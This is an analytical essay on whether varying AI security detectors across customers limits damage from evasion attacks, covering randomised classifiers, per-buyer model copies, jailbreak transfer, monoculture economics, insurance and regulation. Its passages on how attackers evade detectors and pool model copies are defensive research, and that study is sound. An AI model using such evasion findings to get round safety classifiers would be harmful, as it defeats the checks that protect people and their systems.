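Suppose a provider has two detectors, and an attacker has one evasion that beats the first and another that beats the second, but none that beats both. If the provider always uses the same detector, an attacker who knows which one it is succeeds every time. If the provider tosses a coin to choose the detector for each item, either evasion succeeds only half the time, even if the attacker knows both detectors and how the choice is made. Only the result of the toss has to stay secret, much like the key under Kerckhoffs's principle.

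Game theorists call a random choice among fixed rules a mixed strategy. If the provider uses variant *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, an evasion succeeds with probability

sum of *p*ᵢ over the variants that it beats.

The attacker will pick the evasion that beats the variants with the largest total probability, so the provider should choose probabilities that make this largest total as small as possible. If there are *n* variants and each evasion beats only one, equal probabilities are best, and the attacker succeeds with probability 1/*n*. If the provider used one variant 40% of the time, the attacker would prepare for that one and succeed 40% of the time.

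*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) treats the contest as a zero-sum game, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) drops that assumption, since attackers and defenders usually want different things, and still finds that both sides benefit from being unpredictable. It also acknowledges a long-standing doubt about whether real players follow mixed strategies, since a criminal may just reuse whatever worked last time.

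### Sixteen variants and ten tries

Suppose a provider has 16 equally likely variants, and an attacker has an evasion that beats exactly one of them. A single try succeeds with probability 1/16, or about 6%. If the provider draws a new variant for every item, the attacker can keep sending the same evasion, and at least one of ten tries succeeds with probability

1 − (15/16)^10,

or about 48%. After 50 tries the chance is 96%.

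The table shows how quickly the protection disappears if the evasion works against more variants or if failed attempts have no consequences. In the last column, the attacker keeps trying, but each failure has a 10% chance of alerting the defenders, who then stop the attack.

| Variants the evasion beats | One try | Ten tries, no failure noticed | Repeated tries, 10% of failures noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
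| 1 of 16 | 6% | 48% | 40% |
| 4 of 16 | 25% | 94% | 77% |
| All 16 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If an evasion beats every variant, having 16 of them achieves nothing. If nobody notices the failed attempts, an attacker whose evasion beats even one variant will eventually get through. A busy email filter blocks thousands of messages a day, and blocking a message doesn't mean anyone has recognised it as part of a series of attempts.

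Even obvious failures can be hard to act on. In the attack that Shacham and colleagues studied, every wrong guess crashed part of the server. But no administrator could diagnose the problem in 216 seconds, and shutting the server down after a crash would let anyone take it offline. Blocking the sender wouldn't help if the attacker used thousands of machines. Limiting the rate of tries works well only when there are many possibilities. At nine tries a minute, a search would on average take two and a half days with 65,536 possible locations, but less than a minute with 16 variants.

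How often the provider should draw a new variant depends on the attacker. If each of a thousand customers keeps one variant, an evasion that works against only one of the 16 variants will breach 62 or 63 customers, however often the attacker repeats it. If the provider redraws for every item, ten unnoticed tries at each customer will breach about 475 of them. But fixed variants help an attacker who has a different evasion for each variant, because each failed try rules one out. By Shacham and colleagues' formulas, that attacker needs 8.5 tries on average against a fixed variant and 16 if the provider redraws after every try. Constant redrawing therefore only roughly doubles the tries needed by an attacker with many evasions, while giving an attacker with a single evasion far more chances.

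### The dispute over randomised classifiers

In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved that no fixed classifier is the best defence against every attack if attacking carries any penalty for the attacker. They also proved that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers does better in the worst case. They then built a mixture of two image classifiers, training the second on images altered to fool the first. Under attack, the mixture classified 55% of images correctly, compared with 42% for a single classifier trained to resist attacks.

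Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, replied that the test had been too weak. It searched for changes to an image that would raise the average error of the two classifiers, and this can produce a change that fools neither, even when another change would fool one of them. They designed a better search and tried it on a mixture built the same way. The mixture's accuracy was 61.1% under the old test but 40.7% under the new one, below the 45.7% of a single classifier. Mixtures also did worse than single classifiers with all five model designs and all four image collections in the study, and the best policy was to use the stronger classifier every time.

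This is consistent with the proof, which shows that a better mixture exists but not that this recipe finds it. Still, a provider can't rely on a mixture just because a better one exists in theory.

Another of Dbouk and Shanbhag's tests is more worrying for anyone planning to use variants. They took three models that DVERGE's developers had trained not to share weaknesses. Each model was right about 87% of the time on images altered to fool one of the others. If no alteration could fool more than one model, a random choice among the three would be right nearly two-thirds of the time. Under the new search, the random choice was right only 15% of the time, because many alterations fooled two or all three models at once. As with voting ensembles, low transfer between variants doesn't rule out an evasion designed against all of them.

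Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, questioned whether randomness adds anything. They took three randomised defences for image classifiers and made them predictable by using the same random numbers for every image. Two resisted attack about as well as before. The third's accuracy under attack fell from 88% to 67%, but it reached 83% when the defence alternated between two fixed sets of random numbers, and recovered fully with three. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) supports this with a proof that a fixed version of a randomised classifier can perform almost as well if it combines enough random draws.

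These results are evidence against drawing new random numbers for every item, but not against giving each customer a different copy of the model. A provider could draw the random numbers once for each customer. Each customer's copy would then always give the same verdict on the same file, so resubmitting a file that had been caught wouldn't help an attacker. The attackers in the studies by Pinot, Dbouk and their colleagues also had full access to every model, which an attacker on a commercial product would usually lack.

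### Giving every buyer a different copy

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) ran the closest test of per-deployment variation in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*. They imagined a company that sells an image classifier to many buyers, one of whom is malicious. That buyer can study its own copy freely but can't experiment on anyone else's. The team measured how often an altered image that fooled one copy also fooled another.

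| How the seller made the copies | Evasions that also worked on another copy |
|---|---|
| Training each copy separately | 5.4% to 27.0% |
| Adding different artificial weak points, best method | 0.5% to 9.2% |
| Adding weak points, simpler method | 13.5% to 47.7% |
| Linking the model's categories in different ways | 7.9% to 34.0% |
| Separate training and the best method together | 0.1% to 5.3% |

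The best method gives each copy a small added component that draws an attacker's search towards weak points the other copies don't have. The component needs only 2 kilobytes of storage per copy, whereas training a new copy instead took over an hour. With the component added, accuracy on ordinary images fell from 96.3% to 94.5% in one collection and from 95.8% to 95.3% in the other.

The evasion in the earlier example costs $100,000. It would earn only $46,000 if it worked on 9.2% of a thousand organisations' copies, so a criminal wouldn't bother, but at 47.7% it would earn nearly $240,000. The protection therefore depends heavily on how the copies differ, and a customer learns very little from being told only that they do.

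Even the best method mostly moved the weak points instead of removing them. Attackers who could study a copy directly still fooled it on about 95% to 98% of images in four of the six tests, and on 59% and 80% in the other two. The copies protect a customer from evasions that attackers developed elsewhere, but much less from an attacker who can experiment on the customer's own copy.

An attacker can also buy several copies. Zhang, Fang and Chang (2023), in *Adaptive Attractors*, found that the success rate against another buyer's copy rose steadily as attackers pooled more copies. An image that fools many copies is more likely to exploit a weakness in the original model they share. With a revised design, the success rate of one such attack levelled off at around 15%.

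These methods mislead automated searches that follow small changes in a model's answers. They may be less effective against a criminal who guesses that a language model is less likely to flag polite, well-spelled messages, because that weakness comes from the model's training.

### Whether fine-tuning removes a blind spot

Varying the instructions or formats used in each deployment could plausibly shift a detector's errors. When Anand and colleagues changed the format of the activity records in earlier tests on language models, nearly all the models' false alarms changed too. But those were accidental errors on harmless activity, and an attacker would look for evasions that work in every format.

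When Sun and colleagues retrained Llama, its weaknesses moved at least as much as they disappeared. Angell and colleagues found that jailbreaks transferred reliably between models with very similar internal representations. Lightly fine-tuned copies of a model probably keep similar representations, which suggests that they would still share many weaknesses.

Suppose a base model misses ten types of attack. Fine-tuning trains each customer's copy to recognise two of the ten, chosen at random, but makes it miss two types that the base model recognises. Every copy still misses ten types, and each of the original ten still gets past 80% of the copies. An attacker who knows the base model can use any of those ten to breach about 800 of 1,000 customers without studying any customer's copy. To limit that attacker to 100 breaches, fine-tuning would have to remove each original blind spot from 90%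 of the copies.

Local training data may be poorly suited to correcting a shared blind spot. If the base model has been missing a type of attack, the customer's records will label those attacks as harmless, and training on them could make the blind spot worse. The data would help more if it included attacks that analysts had found by other means. But once the provider knows about such an attack, it can train every copy to recognise it, without making the deployments different.

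### What variation costs

A provider with 16 variants has to run every test 16 times, so a set of 10,000 test attacks requires 160,000 verdicts. Random choices for each item also make the results harder to interpret, because testers can't easily tell whether a verdict changed because the attack was different or by chance. Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness where possible, partly because testers can search a fixed defence for weaknesses more thoroughly. Tests of a randomised defence can be badly misleading, as the two results for the same kind of mixture show, 61.1% and 40.7%.

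Varied deployments are also harder to support. Forrest and colleagues acknowledged that identical systems behave consistently and are easier to debug, distribute and maintain. When a customer reports a false alarm, support staff must first find out which variant raised it, and an auditor investigating a breach must also identify the variant involved. The provider can record which variant checked each item, but an intruder who reads those records learns which evasion to use.

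If each customer keeps one variant, some may also get weaker protection than others, as happened to the five groups with separate models in the earlier example. Choosing a variant at random for each item gives everyone the same risk, but that risk can still be higher than with the best model alone. The five models in that example miss 1% to 5% of attacks, so choosing among them at random would miss 3% for everyone, compared with 1% for the best model.

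Variation slows repairs most when an evasion beats every variant, which is also when variation gives no protection. Suppose a provider has 1,000 customers spread across 16 variants, and its only testing team needs two hours to check a repair for each variant. The provider can repair a single variant in two hours, but if an evasion beats all 16, the last customers wait 32 hours. An attacker who reaches 50 customers an hour could breach 100 customers of a uniform service in the two hours before it is repaired, but could reach all 1,000 customers of the varied service before the team finished. Testing the variants in parallel would solve this, but would require more staff and computers.

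### An experiment on real deployments

A provider could set up 100 identical installations of a product and 100 varied ones to test whether variation limits the damage from one attack. The two groups would need similar average detection and false-alarm rates, as in the tests proposed earlier.

Separate teams would get equal time to develop evasions against each group. They would know how the provider had varied the copies, but not which variant each installation used. Each team would study one installation, then five, since real attackers can buy several copies. It would then try each evasion, unchanged, on installations it hadn't studied. The testers would record the share of installations that each evasion defeated on the first try and within ten tries.

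The most effective evasions matter more than the average one, because attackers will reuse them. The testers could therefore count how often an evasion defeated more than half of the copies in a group. If the true rates were 30% for identical copies and 20% for varied ones, the testers would need to try about 300 evasions on each group to detect the difference reliably.

A third group of 100 fine-tuned copies would show how fine-tuning changes the base model's blind spots. The testers would try two sets of evasions on these copies, one developed on the unmodified base model and one developed on each copy. If the first set still defeated 80% of the copies, fine-tuning would have left the shared blind spots largely in place. If the first set mostly failed but the second worked as often as the first does on the base model, fine-tuning would only have replaced the old weaknesses with new ones.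 Blind spots would have disappeared only if both sets worked less often than the first set does on the base model.

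## Whether organisations would choose enough variety on their own

Even if tests showed that variety limits the damage from an attack, organisations would still have to choose it. An organisation that gives up the best model bears all the disadvantages itself, while others get part of the benefit. Choices that make sense for each organisation could therefore leave all of them worse off.

### A better algorithm that hurts both its users

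*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that this can happen in hiring, even if the shared algorithm never breaks down. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, while the two evaluators make independent errors. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

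Suppose there are three candidates, one outstanding and two ordinary. An evaluator ranks them correctly half the time and at random otherwise, and the algorithm ranks them correctly 65% of the time. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate.

| This firm uses | If the other firm uses its evaluator | If the other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | 46% | 42% |
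| The algorithm | 52% | 44% |

Using the algorithm is a dominant strategy, meaning it is a firm's best choice whatever the other firm does. Yet when both firms use it, each has a 44% chance of hiring the outstanding candidate instead of 46%. If the first firm to hire overlooks that candidate, the second uses the same faulty list. An independent evaluator would give the second firm a fresh chance to find them.

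This happens only when the algorithm is moderately better than the evaluators. If it were right less than 60% of the time, using it would no longer be the dominant strategy, and above 75% both firms would gain by sharing it. The theorem likewise states that some more accurate algorithm has this effect, not that every one does.

The proof covers two firms with one vacancy each and needs two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first name on either list must still be better, on average, than the second name on that list. A firm that hires second must also do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking. The proof then uses the level of accuracy at which a firm whose rival uses the algorithm is indifferent between the algorithm and its own evaluator. At that level, sharing the algorithm is worth the same to the firm as using its evaluator against a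 rival that uses the algorithm. By the second condition, that is worth less than using its evaluator against a rival with a less accurate ranking.

The loss may be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) extends the model to any number of firms and proves that self-interested choices always achieve at least half of the best possible total. In the example, the firms together hire the outstanding candidate 88% of the time, compared with 94% if one used the algorithm and the other its evaluator. Raghavan has since become less worried, and in a 2026 paper he and Hedden conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics supposed.

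### What changes when there is an attacker

The hiring theorem doesn't apply directly to security because it assumes that two firms can't hire the same person, whereas both can block the same attack. If a shared model misses 1% of attacks and separate models each miss 2%, both firms are better off sharing, unless something else connects their losses.

An attacker can make one firm's choice of model affect other firms. Attackers gain more from learning to evade a model as more firms adopt it, so its accuracy may fall with each new customer, whereas the hiring algorithm's accuracy stays fixed. A breach at one firm can also spread to its partners.

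The limit on the loss doesn't apply to cyber defence either. It assumes that a ranking is more likely than not to put any two candidates in the right order, and Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos show that the loss has no limit if rankings can violate this assumption freely. An attacker with a working evasion violates it by sending the model items that it reliably gets wrong.

### Two companies and one common model

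Suppose two companies share data and depend on each other's deliveries. Ordinary attacks cost a company $30,000 a year if it uses a common model and $60,000 if it uses a separate one. Attackers work harder to evade the common model because it has many other customers, so its chance of a wholesale evasion is 10% each year, compared with 5% for a separate model. Each wholesale evasion costs the affected company $400,000 and its partner another $400,000.

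| First company | Second company uses the common model | Second company uses a separate model |
|---|---|---|
| Common model | $110,000 each | First pays $90,000, second $120,000 |
| Separate model | First pays $120,000, second $90,000 | $100,000 each |

Each company saves $10,000 by choosing the common model, whatever the other does, but its choice costs the other $20,000. Both therefore choose it, and each pays $110,000 instead of the $100,000 it would pay if neither did.

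Now change one number, so that a breach costs the partner only $100,000, perhaps because the companies have separated their networks.

| First company | Second company uses the common model | Second company uses a separate model |
|---|---|---|
| Common model | $80,000 each | First pays $75,000, second $90,000 |
| Separate model | First pays $90,000, second $75,000 | $85,000 each |

The common model is still each company's best choice, but now it is also best for the two together. It would stop being best for the two together if it cost the partner more than $200,000.

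The tables leave out the extra cost of breaches that happen at the same time. Suppose instead that a breach at one company doesn't harm the other directly and that every model has a 5% chance of wholesale evasion. If both companies are breached at once, each loses an extra $400,000 because outside help is scarce. When one company switches to a separate model, the chance of simultaneous breaches falls from 5% to 0.25%, which saves each company $19,000 a year. The company that switches loses $30,000 to additional ordinary attacks, so neither will switch, although doing so would save the two companies a combined $38,000.

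If the other company offered $15,000 towards the switch, both would gain. Only one of the two should switch, because a second switch would cost another $30,000 and barely reduce the chance of a joint breach. Two companies could arrange this, but thousands of companies that don't know which model the others use could not.

### When variety pays the company that buys it

A large company may diversify its software for its own benefit. In 2011 Pei-yu Chen, Gaurav Kataria and Ramayya Krishnan modelled a firm's network as a queue of failed machines waiting for repair. Machines with the same software tend to fail together, which lengthens the queue. The researchers found that a firm will buy too much of the same software if it considers only the convenience of compatibility, and they worked out when diversifying is worth the expense.

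Suppose a company has 100 machines and can repair ten a day. If all of them fail at once, it loses about 500 machine-days. If it runs two unrelated systems on 50 machines each, a failure of one loses about 125 machine-days. Failures are twice as frequent with two systems, but each loses a quarter as much, so the average loss halves. At $1,000 per machine-day and a 10% yearly chance of failure for each system, variety saves $25,000 a year. The company should add the second system if running it costs less than that.

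This calculation includes only the company's own queue. When a thousand companies are waiting for the same outside responders, each company's failure lengthens the wait for the others, and no company budgets for the delay it causes them.

A company that wants variety may also struggle to find it. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) shows that competing developers can settle on models with identical strengths if the same investments bring them the same results. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), correlated failures came mainly from assumptions the models shared, and using models from more providers did not address this.

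### A failure to coordinate, or no reason to change

Economists have two explanations for why connected firms protect themselves too little, and they call for different remedies. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) studied airlines, which can screen their own passengers' bags but also carry bags transferred from other airlines. They found that identical firms often have two stable outcomes, one in which everyone invests in protection and one in which nobody does.

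Suppose an unprotected company has a 20% chance of a $1 million breach from an outside attack and a 20% chance of one spreading from an unprotected partner. Protection costs $180,000 and stops only the outside attack. The company can lose the $1 million only once.

| This company | If its partner is protected | If its partner is unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Protected | $180,000 | $380,000 |
| Unprotected | $200,000 | $360,000 |

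A company should protect itself if its partner does, but not otherwise. Both would be much better off if both were protected, so each only needs to trust the other to act. In a later paper, also called *Interdependent Security*, Heal and Kunreuther worked out the smallest group of firms whose investment would lead all the others to invest. Persuading that group is the cheapest way to get every firm protected.

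Nagaraj and Lee argue that some firms have no such better outcome to move to. In their model, a firm's prevention removes the same amount of danger whatever other firms do, so its best level of prevention is a dominant strategy. That level is too low because the firm ignores the harm that its own breach would cause elsewhere. If two firms can infect each other with contagion strength *t*, each should do 1 + *t* times as much prevention as it would choose for itself, or 50% more at *t* = 0.5. In a simulated network of 200 firms, a compulsory minimum set at the best level for the whole group reduced expected harm by 39%, though the numbers used were illustrative.

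Their result is about how much firms spend on prevention, not which AI model they buy. The first pair of companies shows how the same reasoning could extend to the choice of a model, but the second table shows that whether it does depends on the numbers.

The two theories differ mainly in whether harms add up. In Kunreuther and Heal's theory, a company gains less from protecting itself if an infected partner may ruin it anyway. In Nagaraj and Lee's, every extra breach adds to the damage, so protection keeps its full value. The first theory better fits a small business that one breach would bankrupt, and the second better fits a bank that suffers many smaller losses.

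If the problem is coordination, an industry association could solve it by getting enough firms to commit publicly, since the others would then want to join. If the low level is best for each firm whatever the others do, a firm would save money by breaking that promise, so changing its choice would take a rule, a charge or weaker connections to its partners. A charge equal to the harm done to others works well in the two-company example. In the first table, a $20,000 charge would lead both companies to choose separate models. In the second, the harm to the partner is only $5,000, and a $5,000 charge would leave both with the common model, which is the right result there.

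Both theories assume that firms know their risks and options, but many customers don't know which model their security product uses. The theories also leave out the supplier. According to research reviewed in *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security* (2017), a security provider that serves many firms can take into account the harm those firms cause one another. The provider has a financial reason to do so only if it pays for breaches, and contracts often limit how much it pays. After the 2024 outage, CrowdStrike's lawyers told Delta that their contract capped CrowdStrike's liability in the single-digit millions, a small fraction of what Delta said it had lost.

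### What insurers can do

Insurers have a direct interest in variety because they pay when many customers fail together. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites a warning from Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon that an insurer may be able to absorb one customer's large loss but can't easily price a failure at an AI provider that affects many customers at once.

Suppose an insurer covers a thousand companies for $1 million each and expects to pay an average of $10,000 a year in claims per company. If they all rely on one model, they could all claim at once, so the insurer may need $1 billion on hand. If investors want an 8% return on that money, each premium rises by $80,000. If the companies were divided equally among five unrelated models, an insurer prepared for two of the models to fail would need $400 million, which would add $32,000 to each premium. The insurer could therefore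 offer a discount of up to $48,000 for variety, which is more than many companies would lose by using a slightly weaker model.

Insurers have often limited what they cover. Since 2023 the Lloyd's of London market has required its standalone cyber policies to exclude certain catastrophic government-backed attacks. After the CrowdStrike outage, the risk-modelling company Parametrix estimated that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of the $5.4 billion that large American companies lost. A customer whose policy excludes failures that hit many companies at once gets no discount for making them less likely.

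Insurers also need to know which models their customers depend on. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) attributes 80% of the market to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but notes that each provider has several model families that fail in different ways. An insurer that counted only providers could overestimate its exposure. If the families share blind spots, it could also underestimate how much exposure remains after a customer changes models. Kunreuther and Heal warned in an earlier version of their paper that insurance and liability wouldn't necessarily lead firms to invest enough.

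### Purchasing rules and disclosure

Governments and other large buyers could require variety in their contracts. Nuclear power has a similar requirement. Since 1993 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has expected designers of digital safety systems to show that one shared software fault couldn't disable a plant's protection. If it could, they must provide a different means of doing the same job. That works for a small number of plants with large budgets and close inspection, but a town council buying email security lacks the money and expertise to do the same.

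A rule requiring only two brands would achieve little if both ran on the same model. Buyers first need to know which model each product uses, which decisions depend on it, and which model takes over if it fails. Vendors should also have to report model changes, because a customer's two products could stop being independent if one vendor switches to the model the other uses.

*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) proposes that financial firms tell supervisors about the data and models they have in common. Its simulation of trading agents shows why supervisors need more than a list of suppliers. The correlation between the agents' positions was about the same in calm and stressful markets, but the risk of them suffering heavy losses together rose from 39.2% to 79.3% under stress. A supervisor of defensive AI would similarly need to know how products perform against the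 same attacks, especially attacks designed to evade them.

Publishing a full list of who uses which AI model would help attackers choose a model to study and find its customers. Vendors could instead tell their customers, insurers and supervisors in confidence which models their products use. The supervisors could then publish figures for each industry without naming organisations.

### Oversight of critical suppliers

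Financial regulators already have powers over suppliers whose failure could disrupt many firms. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) explains that supervising each bank separately isn't enough, because no bank can see how many others depend on the same model or fix that dependence alone. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers. It also lets European authorities oversee the most critical suppliers directly by requesting information, inspecting them and recommending changes.

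The first DORA list, published in November 2025, named 19 suppliers. They included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. In the UK's similar regime, the Treasury decides which suppliers count as critical third parties. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), designation mainly gives those suppliers governance duties similar to those of the financial firms they serve.

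According to Nagaraj and Lee, no regulatory regime treated a provider of foundation models as a critical third party as of August 2026. The European authorities revise their list of critical third parties every year, so they could add one later. The cloud companies on the 2025 list also host AI models, so overseeing them may make those models less likely to go offline. But a model can still miss an attack when the cloud service hosting it is reliable.

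Nagaraj and Lee argue that foundation models already fit the criteria for designation, which concern how important a supplier is, how hard it is to replace and how many firms rely on it. They also want a charge that rises with concentration, because designation makes a supplier safer without giving its customers any variety. Designation regimes protect the financial system, so a hospital or water company would benefit only if it happened to use a designated supplier.

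### The danger of making people use a worse model

Compulsory variety could leave some organisations with worse protection, as in the earlier example where the worst of five models missed five times as many attacks as the best. Capping any model's share at 50% would be a milder rule. Suppose a thousand organisations use a model that misses 1% of ordinary attacks, and the cap moves half of them to one that misses 2%. If one campaign a month targets every organisation, average breaches rise from 120 to 180 a year. Suppose each model also has an independent 5% chance each year of being evaded at every organisation that uses it. The cap then reduces total losses only if a breach costs at least 2.3 times as much when all thousand organisations are breached together as it does otherwise.

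A paper on models that advise farmers how much fertiliser to use gives a more general rule. In *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026), farms choose between a better model with error *r*₁ and a worse one with error *r*₂. The correlation between the errors of farms that use the same model is ρ, and λ is the extra weight given to errors that add up across farms. When there are many farms, moving some of them to the worse model helps if

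λ > (*r*₂ − *r*₁) ÷ (2ρ*r*₁).

If the worse model has twice the error and farms using the same model make identical errors, moving some farms to the worse model helps only when λ is above 0.5. At λ = 1, the best result comes from moving one farm in six, far fewer than a 50% limit would move.

The formula also changes if the two models tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have a covariance equal to half the better model's error, moving farms to the worse model helps only when λ is above 1, instead of 0.5. If the overlap is large enough, moving them never helps. The farms' errors are accidental, so the formula leaves out the attacker's incentives. But the overlap in AI models' security mistakes suggests that a limit on market share could give defenders all the disadvantages of a weaker model and little of the variety the limit was meant to create.

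Regulators could avoid part of this cost by requiring a second check only for the most critical systems and letting organisations keep their preferred model. The second check can be less accurate than the model if it works differently. It would still cost money and raise false alarms, so requiring it of every small business could take money that would protect them better if spent on installing patches.
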